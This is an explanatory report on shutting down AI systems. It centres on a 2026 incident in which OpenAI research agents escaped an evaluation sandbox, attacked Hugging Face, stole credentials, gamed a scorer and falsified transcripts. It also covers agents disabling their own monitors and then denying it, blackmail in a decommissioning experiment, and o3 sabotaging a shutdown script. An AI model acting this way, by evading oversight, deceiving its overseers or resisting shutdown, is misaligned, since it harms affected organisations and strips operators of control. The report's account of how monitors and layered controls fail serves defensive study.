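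Stopping a system also becomes harder to justify as people come to depend on it. If a disaster would cost $50 billion and a stop that prevents it costs $200 million, stopping is worthwhile once the chance of disaster exceeds 0.4%. If hospitals, banks and shops then build the system into their work and the cost of a stop rises to $5 billion, the chance of disaster has to exceed 10%. The operators then need much stronger evidence to justify a stop, even though the system is no safer than before.

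Keeping a fallback lowers that threshold again. Perez proposes requiring hospitals, banks and utilities to maintain a minimum service without AI, enough to assess urgent patients, authorise payments or keep water flowing. They would have to practise providing it, since a written plan will not help staff who have forgotten how to work without the system. The supervising authority would also need a plan, in case it relies on the AI it has to stop.

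The person at the switch may also be badly placed to judge whether to use it. People tend to defer to machines even when the machines are wrong, and their attention fades when they watch something that rarely needs action. According to a review of 41 policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms, cited by Perez, the policies made the algorithms seem legitimate by promising a check that people cannot perform. Overseers may then take the blame for a system they never really controlled, a role some legal scholars call a "liability sponge".

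Fear of blame can make a person more or less willing to order a stop. A railway passenger who uses the emergency alarm without reasonable cause can be fined, which discourages pranks but may also make an unsure passenger hesitate. California and Connecticut bar AI developers from retaliating against certain employees who report catastrophic risks. A company could give similar protection to staff who stop a system in good faith but turn out to be wrong.

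Delay is harder to notice than refusal, because each request for another test can sound reasonable. The order in which people learn of a problem may add to the delay. Under the EU's rules, a business that identifies a serious incident must tell the provider first and the authorities afterwards. Perez wants the business to tell both at once, so that the company with the most to lose from a stop doesn't hear first. Eran Kahana of Stanford Law School told Hall that companies need to decide in advance how they will respond, which would leave less to argue about during the emergency.

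A capable system might try to influence the decision to shut it down. In an Anthropic experiment that Perez describes, models working for a simulated company learned that an executive planned to decommission them. Leading models blackmailed him in 79% to 96% of runs. The situation was artificial, and models often suspect that such scenarios are tests, so the rates don't predict how often this would happen in a real office. But keeping the off-switch out of the system's reach doesn't protect against blackmail, because blackmail works on the person with the authority to order a stop.

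Less dramatic influence may be harder to resist. An AI adviser that has been useful for months could tell an official that the evidence is weak, or that a shutdown would endanger patients. Sometimes it would be right, so the official needs to check with people who don't rely on the same system.

Strangers can abuse a shutdown mechanism by persuading the agent to use it. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges to someone who had only changed his display name to match the owner's. Anyone who sends a stop command must therefore prove who they are and that they are entitled to give it, and this check should run outside the agent.

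## How escaped agents were detected and stopped in 2026

Agents running on OpenAI's own research systems attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI did not begin stopping them until six days after the attack ended, even though it had built the models, employed the staff who could end a run, and needed nobody's permission to do so.

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can turn a software weakness into a working attack. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards so that the scores would reflect the models' full ability. It relied on the test environment to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another. The attack involved agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol and agents based on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The research model's agents did most of the damage.

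### From the first warning to the stop

OpenAI's technical report gives the day of most of the company's decisions and the exact minute of some events. The last column of the table gives the time from each event to 17:37 UTC on 19 July, when responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs.

| Date | What happened | Time until the stop |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team sees an agent exchanging messages with other agents, and forbidden internet access, during training | 54 days |
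| 27 June | A security alert fires. On-call staff trace it to ExploitGym and advise that the run need not stop | 22 days |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that agents have administrator control of an internal service, and take it offline | 14 days |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking evaluations | 12 days |
| 11 July | Agents first get into Hugging Face's systems, where they stay active until 13 July | 8.5 days |
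| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has had an intruder | 3 days |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A security alert starts the investigation that leads to the stop | 5 hours 34 minutes |

The agents got back onto the internet at 00:06 on 8 July, soon after the evaluations resumed. OpenAI had about 77 hours to notice, decide and act before the agents first extracted data from Hugging Face, but it took about 282 hours.

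Hugging Face ended the attack itself by cutting the agents off on 13 July, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR (formerly ARC Evals). iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* reports that, according to people familiar with the investigation, OpenAI noticed the attack only well after Hugging Face had contained it and someone had alerted the FBI.

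On 19 July, a monitoring tool detected unusual activity in OpenAI's own research systems, which agents were by then breaking into. The alert did not reveal the link to Hugging Face. OpenAI discovered that on 20 July, when its responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company.

### Where the chain broke

People at OpenAI noticed the danger in May and June, but the response failed at the second step, deciding what to do about it. The responders on 27 June had worked out that agents were using an internal service to message each other and to reach other parts of the network. They were able to end the run but advised against doing so.

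That advice was probably not the decisive mistake, even though it came two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. The evaluations did stop for about two days in early July, and responders revoked the agents' credentials, closed the gap the agents had used and rebuilt the service. Within about a day of the restart, the agents had found another gap. A stop on 27 June followed by the same kind of repair would probably have delayed the agents by only a few days.

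The restart on 7 July was therefore the more serious failure. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the leaders of the July response did not know about the agents' message board or understand why it mattered, although one team had seen such activity in May and another in June. They treated the episode as a software fault and fixed it. The agents still tended to pool what they learned to get around restrictions when the evaluations resumed. OpenAI now says that some of the early signals should have triggered an earlier response.

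From 8 July, the first step, detection, also failed. OpenAI had monitors that read models' chains of thought, but it did not run them on these evaluations. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers thought important.

### Five and a half hours, then ten days

On 19 July, responders stopped the first run 5 hours and 34 minutes after the alert. That was quick compared with the weeks before, but the agents kept working throughout. Two hours and 40 minutes after the alert, they read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. Two hours later they created an administrator account for themselves, one of 22 that they made. Responders deleted that account at 00:55 the next morning, more than seven hours after they had begun stopping the runs.

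Agents' discoveries also remained available to other agents after a run ended. On 19 July, agents in a separate run, based on a different model, found what earlier agents had stored on a shared service and used it to regain administrator access. Stopping only the original agents would not have stopped these later ones.

Shutting down every copy took much longer than stopping the first runs. By 23 July staff had reported that every workload of the research model's family was shut down, and OpenAI had locked away the weights. On 25 July it stopped all training and inference on the main model and the models derived from it. On 29 July it found and shut down one more checkpoint, a saved version from the same family that had been handling little traffic and that the 23 July report had missed.

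All these copies were on OpenAI's own machines, and OpenAI mobilised the whole company to find them. It still took ten days from the alert, which seems to be mainly because nobody had a complete and reliable list of what was running. A developer can test for this problem with little effort by picking a model at random, ordering every copy stopped and having a second team look for any still running.

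### What the agents were after

OpenAI invited two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on controlling untrusted AI, to examine the agents' behaviour independently. They spent six days at the company and counted roughly 1,200 agents that had found the message board. Those agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

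Many of the agents had impossible tasks. OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from those 198. Within hours, the agents worked out how to produce the answers without solving the tasks. But they wrongly believed that an automated scorer would also read their transcripts and reject any answer obtained by cheating. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI puts more weight on the search for solutions as a motive, but it agrees that days of further hacking did not raise the agents' scores.

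Some agents refused to take part. One had doubts and waited, but then took another agent's go-ahead, posted with a six-minute deadline, as authorisation. Relying on the agents' scruples to slow them down would have gained an operator only a few minutes.

Neither investigation reported that the agents aimed to avoid shutdown. They behaved much as instrumental convergence predicts, collecting access and credentials that would be useful for almost any goal, but they did so in pursuit of a test score. The stop on 19 July was therefore an easy case. By that afternoon the agents had administrator access to a research cluster and credentials for the monitoring tool, so they were well placed to interfere with the responders if they had wanted to. The responders' success is weak evidence that they would also succeed against agents that tried to resist shutdown.

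OpenAI had also removed protections that its customers' agents have. In its later experiments, the instructions and software used in ChatGPT could reduce a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. The incident is therefore weak evidence of how often a commercial product would do this. It is more informative about internal testing, where developers run their newest models and sometimes switch safeguards off.

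The agents' interest in the scorer also made their transcripts less reliable for investigators. In about 7% of the roughly 1,300 transcripts METR reviewed, an agent had falsified part of the record of what it ran. The examples were small, obvious experiments, but METR could not rule out subtler ones. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. That is hard to reconcile with METR's finding, because OpenAI supplied the transcripts METR read. Until somebody explains the difference, a responder should check an agent's transcript against records kept elsewhere.

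METR's evidence has limits. Most transcripts were too long for people to read, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to search them. They concentrated on 7 to 13 July, and their remit did not cover OpenAI's safeguards or response. The times in the table come from OpenAI, and METR did not check them.

### Whether the new monitors would have caught it

OpenAI says that if its current chain-of-thought monitors had been running in July, they would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. By that account, the page would have come by early on 10 July at the latest, when the agents had been online for up to two days but had not yet harmed Hugging Face.

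The claim is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. However, OpenAI acknowledges that it used hindsight from its investigation to make the monitor better at catching the kinds of behaviour seen in the incident. A monitor adjusted after an incident should catch that incident, so the result is weak evidence that it would catch the next one. A monitor that would have paged staff on 10 July is also much less useful if it raises a hundred false alarms a day. Later models may also reveal less in their reasoning.

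Paging staff also does not stop a run by itself. On 27 June, staff received an alert, understood much of what it meant and let the run continue.

### Thirty minutes to rule out a real alarm

OpenAI's new rule addresses that weakness. The company aims for its monitors to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying, and the most severe alerts page people at any hour. If those people can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. By contrast, the run in June continued unless somebody made a case for stopping it.

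The rule would have helped on 19 July. Even if the notification and the decision had each taken the full 30 minutes, the pause would have been due at 13:03, an hour and 40 minutes before the agents read the stored secrets.

It is less clear whether the rule would have forced a pause on 27 June. The responders knew that day's alert was accurate but judged that the activity did not justify a stop. The rule would have required a pause if "false positive" means only an incorrect alert, but staff could have made the same decision again if the term also covers real activity they consider harmless. OpenAI should define the term in writing and specify who may approve a restart, which it says it is also clarifying.

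An hour is still too slow to prevent some harms, and the rule depends on people answering the page. OpenAI is building a dead man's switch that terminates an evaluation if they don't respond within a short time. It is also developing a tool to halt evaluations across the company by workload, agent or task. It eventually aims for "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". Evaluations and training runs are a good place to start, because a mistaken shutdown there wastes some computing and researchers' time but doesn't cut off a hospital or a bank.

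The improved monitoring may have faced its first serious test on 20 September. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, California alleges in a complaint filed on 16 November that an agent escaped its sandbox during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot. The state also alleges that OpenAI detected this within minutes, but that the run did not stop automatically and continued for two more hours until human reviewers intervened. No court has tested these allegations. If they are right, detection had improved from days to minutes, but the decision to intervene took four times as long as the new rule allows for a severe alert. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reports that OpenAI then resumed work on its test security because the upgrades after July had proved insufficient.

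### Delays in the other incidents

After the July attack, Anthropic and Meta both said that their models had also hacked real systems during tests before release, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Anthropic disclosed its cases on 30 July. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) reports that they dated back to April and involved misconfigured evaluations.

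OpenAI disclosed four more incidents in October, involving financial, medical and government data. It rated two of them critical but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*.

| Incident | What the interval covers | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | First intrusion to OpenAI's alert | 8 days |
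| Hugging Face | Alert to first runs stopped | 5 hours 34 minutes |
| Anthropic's tests | Earliest breach to public disclosure | 3 to 4 months |
| OpenAI's two critical cases | Event to discovery or disclosure | Months |
| 20 September, as alleged | Escape to detection | Minutes |
| 20 September, as alleged | Detection to stop | 2 hours |

The longest intervals are measured to the date of disclosure, so the companies may have noticed much sooner. The sample is also skewed. According to the complaint, as reported by IBTimes UK, OpenAI had made 27 loss-of-control incidents public by the time of the lawsuit but had told investigators of more than 80. Not all of those were successful attacks, and neither count includes incidents that nobody has noticed. OpenAI told NPR that the lawsuit singles it out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified.

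On 18 June, an OpenAI agent got past repeated access blocks and entered non-public parts of Australia's Medicare statistics service, according to the AI Incident Database. It was researching public spending on medicines rather than taking a hacking test like some of the other agents. It read non-public files and wrote others to an internal server, though officials knew of no personal information that it had accessed. OpenAI notified the Australian government. A tripwire that counted blocked attempts could have suspended the agent before it got in, without needing to read its reasoning, because an ordinary research task should rarely require many attempts to open a blocked page.

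### When an agent switches off the alarm

Two cases in October were smaller but more relevant to external shutdown, because the agents disabled monitoring. On 3 October an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol switched off alerts to OpenAI's security team while repairing a testing system. According to ABC Audio's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), the agent took an earlier, unrelated instruction not to send messages as a reason to silence the alerts. On 6 October OpenAI discovered that a GPT-6 Astra agent had removed a program's monitor while moving the program to a new system. The agent then told the user that it had not removed the monitor.

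OpenAI says it does not yet have a satisfying explanation for the agents' behavior. They may have been overzealous in following their instructions, or they may have some tendency to evade monitoring. Both agents had considered whether to preserve the safeguards. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that the company had seen several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off.

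The motive matters little for a shutdown guarantee, because a missing monitor raises no alarm either way, and the 30-minute rule never takes effect if nobody is paged. Both agents were doing ordinary programming work that gave them access to the monitoring they weakened. OpenAI could remove that access, but programmers sometimes have good reasons to change monitoring code and will want agents to help. OpenAI could also let a run continue only while a monitor outside the agent's reach keeps renewing its permission, so an agent that removed its monitor would stop its own run.

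## How much assurance the layers give together as capability rises

*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, a system OpenAI introduced in November 2026 that lets a research job continue only while it has permission. Every job has its own identity number. Whenever a job needs output from a model, the software that runs the model checks with Control Room that the job may continue. Within 35 seconds of a stop order, the job can no longer get output from any model. If Control Room goes down, all requests fail, so an agent can't keep working by crashing it.

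The 35 seconds start only when the order arrives, as CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out, and the job's own program may keep running without the model. A monitor, which is itself another model, has to notice the danger first, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. OpenAI has not published independent test results or said how often it has used the system. Even with perfect data on Control Room, anyone judging the whole arrangement would need to know how often the other safeguards fail at the same time.

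### Combining the layers

When each layer can prevent the harm on its own, the harm happens only if every layer fails, whereas the stop chain fails if any one of its steps does. Suppose an agent faces a container that keeps it off the internet, a tripwire that suspends it automatically, and a licence that soon expires. If each fails 10% of the time, independently of the others, all three fail 0.1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001).

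*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) compares independent layers with layers that fail together. Ten independent layers that each fail 10% of the time would all fail at once in one case in ten billion. But if whatever defeats one layer always defeats the rest, all ten fail 10% of the time, as often as a single layer would.

Real arrangements fall somewhere in between. Add to the three-layer example a 5% chance of a single cause that defeats every layer:

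0.05 + (0.95 × 0.001) ≈ 5.1%

The arrangement now fails about fifty times as often as independent layers would. Adding a fourth layer of the same quality would lower the chance of failure only to 5.01%, while halving the chance of the common cause would lower it to 2.6%. Once the layers are reasonably good, most of the remaining risk comes from causes of failure they share.

*An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022) defines a common-cause failure as one in which two or more components fail together because of a shared cause and a mechanism that couples them. The beta factor is the share of a component's failures that come from such causes. If each of the three layers fails 10% of the time and the beta factor is 10%, all three fail together about 1.1% of the time, about ten times the rate for independent layers.

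Nuclear engineers have dealt with this problem for decades. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission warns that common causes can be a major source of failure in highly redundant systems, and gives the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island as an example. Nobody has comparable records for AI off-switches, so any beta factor for them is largely a judgment.

### What could defeat several layers at once

| Common cause | How it defeats several layers | What would help |
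|---|---|---|
| Shared credentials | One stolen login opens the container, the monitor and the off-switch | Separate accounts and keys for each layer |
| Shared software or hardware | A hidden flaw exists in every layer that uses the faulty part | Layers of different designs, including a simple breaker |
| Monitors built from the same model | The monitor has the agent's blind spots | Another company's model, and meters that don't use a model |
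| One operations team | The same people miss the alarm, delay the stop and restart too early | A second team with its own records and power to stop |
| A system that attacks several layers | It looks for whatever the layers have in common | Layers it can't reach from one place |

The agents that broke into Hugging Face had obtained credentials for the monitoring tool as well as for much of the research system. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI has since removed potentially vulnerable shared services and reduced standing privileges. OpenAI also expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. If one family of models writes the container's code, reviews the alarms and checks the repairs, a fault in that family could weaken all three.

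Copying a safeguard does little about hidden flaws, because the copy has them too. NRC's *Guidance for Evaluation of Defense in Depth and Diversity* (2024) therefore calls for reviewers of digital control systems to assess diversity as a protection against latent design defects. In AI, software safeguards may all be exposed to flaws in the hardware they run on. In TechRadar's *'The models are really devious'*, Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, says that much safety work assumes the hardware is secure and that people can pull the plug. He wants kill switches built into the hardware so that people don't have to rely on that assumption.

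The last row of the table differs from the others because it isn't a matter of chance. Unlike a software fault, a capable agent may search for the point where two safeguards meet. Booz Allen, a consulting firm, had frontier models attack an isolated laboratory network that stood in for a factory. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026) reports that one point of access gave a model a route to fourteen industrial devices. The model identified that it could command the equipment and falsify the operators' screens at the same time. Operators who relied on those screens would have lost control of the equipment and their means of noticing the loss.

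The 5% in the example can therefore rise as the system improves, even if nobody changes the layers. If it reached 50%, the layers together would fail about half the time, though each would still pass its old tests.

### What successful tests prove

Suppose a developer tests the whole arrangement 300 times and every stop works. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of 300 successes in a row would be 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 5%. The developer can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 tests without a failure. One failure among the 300 tests would raise the limit from about 1% to about 1.6%.

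Testing the layers separately can make them look much safer together than they are. If three layers each pass 300 tests, multiplying their upper bounds of about 1% gives a combined failure rate of one in a million, but that calculation assumes the layers fail independently, which separate tests can't establish. Testing the layers together can reveal a shared cause of failure if the tests include the conditions that produce it. A cause that defeats all the layers 5% of the time would then produce about 15 failures in 300 tests, but one that does so 0.5% of the time would have a 22% chance of producing none.

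These bounds apply only if future cases resemble the tests, and a small change can be enough to break that condition. In the May 2025 version of Palisade Research's shutdown experiment, OpenAI's o3 was told to allow a shutdown but sabotaged the shutdown script in 7 of 100 runs, according to Live Science's *OpenAI's 'smartest' AI model was explicitly told to shut down*. Those runs would have put the 95% upper bound at about 13%, but that bound was correct only for runs that included the instruction. The Hans India's *AI Shutdown Failure* reports that when the researchers removed the instruction, o3 resisted in 79 of 100 runs.

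A system that behaves differently under test breaks the same condition, and more tests can't fix this. If it accepts shutdown whenever it recognises a test and resists otherwise, it will pass all 300 tests, or all 3,000. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that the tests are unrepresentative in this way, and assumes a 100% failure rate if they are. The bound on the failure rate becomes 0.1 + (0.9 × 0.01), or 10.9%. Ten times as many tests would reduce it only to about 10.1%.

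Some results are less vulnerable to this problem. If the system can't reach a breaker, its belief about whether it is in a test doesn't affect whether the breaker cuts the power. Testers can instruct a model to attack the parts it can reach, instead of waiting to see whether it chooses to. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that teams of the company's strongest models continually try to reach the live internet, cross security boundaries and contact agents they should be isolated from. This measures ability more than inclination, so it is better evidence for an external guarantee, although a model could hold back.

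Test results are evidence only about the models tested. A more capable successor may find a route that they missed, or have more time to look for one. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks that failed during internal use in ways that the existing pre-release evaluations had not captured. If an agent has a 0.1% chance of getting past the layers in each hour, a one-hour test carries only that 0.1% chance, but a 100-hour project carries a chance of about 9.5%. A developer that lengthens the runs needs new tests, even if the model is the same.

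### Running a shutdown drill

Automated tests can repeat the mechanical part of a stop thousands of times, but they don't test the people involved, as a drill does. Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* describes a "stand-down drill", in which an organisation tells its agents to stop, then checks that they have stopped all activity and can no longer access any system. The agents should be working as a team when they are told to stop, because tests of one agent can miss what several do together.

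A system's own confirmation that it has stopped is not enough. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* describes a hypothetical military logistics system that acknowledges an order to stop redirecting shipments, while an agent handling some of the work for it carries on through another service.

Suppose testers start a harmless but forbidden activity at 02:00 without warning the staff on duty. An alert fires at 02:06, someone answers it at 02:20 and orders a stop at 02:35, and the control screen reports success at 02:36. The network's own records show that a delegated process on another machine sent its last request at 03:10. The activity took 70 minutes to stop, and for the last 34 the staff believed it had already stopped.

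A drill should record:

- the start and end of each step in the stop chain, by a clock the agents can't change;
- every copy, login, scheduled task and delegated process that staff found, and any that they missed;
- which layers failed, and which of them failed together;
- what the staff believed at each point, compared with independent records;
- whether anything restarted after the power and network came back;
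- whether essential work continued without the AI.

Testers should sometimes disable one layer beforehand to see whether the others work without it. They should also vary the hour and the staff, since an announced drill on a weekday morning shows only how fast a prepared team can respond.

Drills are too rare to establish a low failure rate. Twelve monthly drills without a failure show, at 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 22%. Drills are much better at finding faults, such as a missing entry in the list of running copies.

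Real incidents can add to the record. In its July incident, AISI ended the runs and isolated the machines within an hour, according to Eurasia Review. *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, from the same publication, proposes a common format for near misses that covers the agent's assignment, the boundary it crossed, the evidence, the containment and the effects. If developers used the same format for drills, they could check whether their drills resemble what goes wrong in practice.

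### What a safety case for shutdown would have to argue

Test results and drill records still need an argument that connects them to the guarantee. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Other safety-critical industries use safety cases.

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". It says matching the rigour of safety cases in aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because each new level of capability brings complexity nobody has seen before. By November, OpenAI required an approved safety case for every research job in which a model acts as an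 agent.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists some of the proposed contents. Developers would attack their own sandboxes with models from the training run, set limits on how often a model may recognise tests, and keep agents' transcripts in storage that nobody can edit. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report, adds that several senior managers could each veto a run, and a run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a serious alert in time. Developers would also be able to trace where they had used a misaligned model's output, for example to train or grade other models.

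Most of these measures would help with shutdown. Tracing, for example, matters because switching off a model does not affect the models it helped to train. Two measures do less than they appear to. Storage that nobody can edit preserves a transcript exactly, including anything false that the agent wrote in it. Several managers with vetoes are not several independent layers, because they work for the same company, face the same deadlines and probably read the same documents. An outside reviewer with separate evidence would add more than another manager.

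OpenAI's guidelines cover only reinforcement-learning runs, so a model in public use would need its own case. A safety case for shutdown would have to establish that:

1. the guarantee names the model, its tools, the machines, the time allowed and the acceptable chance of failure;
2. monitors would notice the danger in time without raising more false alarms than staff can handle;
3. a person or an automatic rule would order the stop in time;
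4. the cut-off would work even if the agent controlled the software around it;
5. the stop would reach every copy before the weights could leave;
6. nothing could restart without a new decision;
7. the chance of a common-cause failure is low enough;
8. the developer knows which changes would end the guarantee, such as a new model, a new tool or a longer run.

The seventh claim is probably the hardest to support. A case that simply assumed safeguards fail independently would be nearly worthless. But estimating how often they fail together requires records of both failures and runs in which nothing went wrong, and developers publish very little of either. OpenAI released six incident reports in September but said they did not indicate how often such behaviour occurred, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*.

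### The guarantee at three levels of capability

The eighth claim requires a way to tell when a system has become too capable for the old evidence to apply. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes a gap between what AI systems can do and what people can control, but notes that neither has an agreed scale. In late 2026 OpenAI suggested basing shared capability limits on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, together with other evaluations. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses improvements that come from step-by-step reasoning.

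For shutdown it is more useful to compare the system with the people and tools that have to stop it.

| | Weaker than its overseers | Matches expert attackers | Far beyond expert attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | Overseers can usually catch it by checking the work | It may recognise tests and pass them | Good behaviour in a test proves almost nothing |
| Exfiltration | Well-configured barriers should hold | Software barriers may fail, but physical limits on traffic still help | It may find routes nobody has thought of, including through people |
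| Monitoring | People and trusted models can follow what it does | Separate meters remain useful, its own reasoning less so | People may not understand what they observe |
| Best available evidence | Attacks by stronger models, and thousands of full tests | Attacks by experts and equally capable models, and surprise drills | No tests against an attacker of equal ability that people can trust |

If a system is weaker than its overseers, the developer can have a stronger model attack the shutdown arrangement. If that model can't prevent a shutdown, the weaker system probably can't either. A reasonable guarantee would be that operators can stop every copy on the named machines within five minutes, with at most a 0.1% chance of failure. Supporting this guarantee would take about 3,000 full tests without a failure, as well as drills. The developer must still check that the system is weaker at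 hacking and persuasion, because a model that is poor at most tasks can still excel at one. It must also test as many agents together as it plans to run.

The best models of 2026 are at or near the level of expert attackers in computer security. In Booz Allen's tests they met all eight attack objectives, mostly by methods a skilled engineer could also have used. The tests took place in an imitation laboratory, and its defences sometimes slowed or flagged the models. But in one run a model went from breaching the outer defences to acting inside the control zone in just over 16 minutes. OpenAI's rule allows up to an hour for the alert and the decision to pause, so at this level the stop has to be automatic.

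The guarantee also has to hold if the system takes over any software it can reach. For one version of the model on an isolated site, the developer could guarantee a stop within a minute of an automatic trigger. After 300 tests against expert attackers without a failure, the developer could claim at most a 1% chance of failure against attacks like those. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access, which makes a claim about exfiltration easier to defend. The claim that monitoring would detect trouble is weaker, and should rest on meters outside the system as well as on the model's written reasoning.

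Turchin thinks that using many independent measures (he lists more than fifty) could give a relatively high chance of containing a system of human-level ability. He would also limit how often people use it. If each use has a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophic error, there is about a 90% chance of getting through 1,000 uses without one. At the same error rate, a service handling a million requests a day would average 100 such errors daily. This level of assurance therefore suits a few carefully chosen tasks much better than a public product.

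Turchin considers it unsafe to run a system far more capable than expert attackers even once, whatever question it is asked, and argues that containment is useful only for preventing such a system from being created. Opening a circuit breaker would still stop the computation on the machines it supplies, because they need power however intelligent the system is. But nobody could show that the operators would recognise the danger, remain willing to open the breaker, and do so before the system had started something that would continue without it. The only attacker strong enough to test the arrangement would be another system of the same kind, and if it reported finding no way out, the testers would have no good reason to believe it.

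Any failure rate quoted for this level would be a guess, because no relevant tests could support it. But the evidence could justify stopping training before the model becomes more capable than the attackers that the arrangement has withstood.

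## Whether external shutdown removes the need for alignment

External shutdown may protect people from an AI system whose goals nobody has got right, as long as the system stays below some level of capability. A developer that stops training at that level doesn't have to find out what goals a more capable model would have. Many writers think safety beyond that level depends on alignment, which means giving a system goals that match what people intend. They disagree about where the level lies and how much alignment a more capable system would need.

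### Where outside controls can be enough

The case for relying on outside controls has three premises:

1. If a system can't interfere with any step of the stop chain, its motives make no difference to whether a stop succeeds.
2. Attackers at least as capable as the system can test whether it could interfere.
3. Such attackers exist for many useful systems.

If all three are true, developers can guarantee that they can stop those systems without knowing their goals. The argument works, but it only covers stopping. A developer that has to keep switching off an assistant because it falsifies its results can control the assistant but can't get useful work from it.

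Being able to shut down an AI also doesn't help against harm that nobody recognises. Turchin borrows an example from the writer Stanisław Lem, in which an AI changes the composition of toothpaste because it calculates that this will eventually lower human fertility and so solve the world's ecological problems. The AI doesn't break through any barrier or plan to rebel, so people would have no apparent reason to stop it, even though they could.

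Outside controls can also give a developer time to study and correct a contained system. How much time depends on how soon other projects catch up. A developer with a three-month lead gains only three months, even if it pauses for a year. Turchin points out that boxing an AI keeps it from gaining a decisive advantage over other AIs, so a less careful project may produce a dangerous AI first.

### Why some call it a stopgap

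Bostrom regarded capability control as a short-term measure. According to *Superintelligence 20*, a reading-group summary of his book, he thought people would eventually have to select an AI's motives.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI give a more detailed argument in *Can we just pull the plug?*, on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that an AI smarter than people would have a strong incentive to hide its plans until it was too late to respond, and that its developer might not notice when it became able to escape. By the time anyone noticed, the AI could be running in a rogue state's data centre, or as smaller copies on stolen computers, and unplugging the original would achieve little. They add that companies don't like to shut down products that earn them revenue, and that companies found reasons to dismiss each incident in which they saw a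 model planning to steal its own weights.

The claim about companies needs updating, because in 2026 OpenAI shut down a whole family of models and paused training, but only after its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The claim about hidden plans is harder to test. Those agents wrote openly about what they were doing, so they aren't an example of it. But a system that successfully hid its plans while waiting for a chance to act would leave no such record, so people would detect only the systems that hid their plans badly.

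A review in Lawfare objects that the book's thesis depends on three questions it doesn't settle: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. The third matters most for external shutdown. If several misaligned systems try to escape and fail before one is able to succeed, developers will learn something from each attempt, but they won't have that chance if the first serious attempt succeeds.

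In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) raise a different objection, which applies even if the barriers hold. They think it unwise to build a system that wants to resist its creators but can't. Such a system keeps searching for a way around the barrier, and even if its creators expect the search to fail, they have built something that will harm them if it succeeds. They compare this to trying to fix a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil.

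Developers have good reason to work on an AI's motives, but they still need an external barrier because nobody can yet inspect a large model and confirm that it has no tendency to resist shutdown. A developer who believes the model's motives have been fixed may be wrong. The barrier has drawbacks in either case, but it is the only protection if the developer is wrong.

### Turchin's middle position

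Turchin argues that many containment measures together could contain a human-level system even if each one is unreliable. He supposes that developers use about 30 measures and that each fails 90% of the time. If the failures are independent, all 30 fail only about 4% of the time (0.9<sup>30</sup> ≈ 0.042).

The result depends heavily on both assumptions. A 10% chance of a common cause that defeats every measure would raise the failure rate to about 14%. If a much more capable system could defeat each measure 99% of the time, it would defeat all 30 about 74% of the time. So layers that are worth having around a human-level system can be nearly useless around a superintelligent one.

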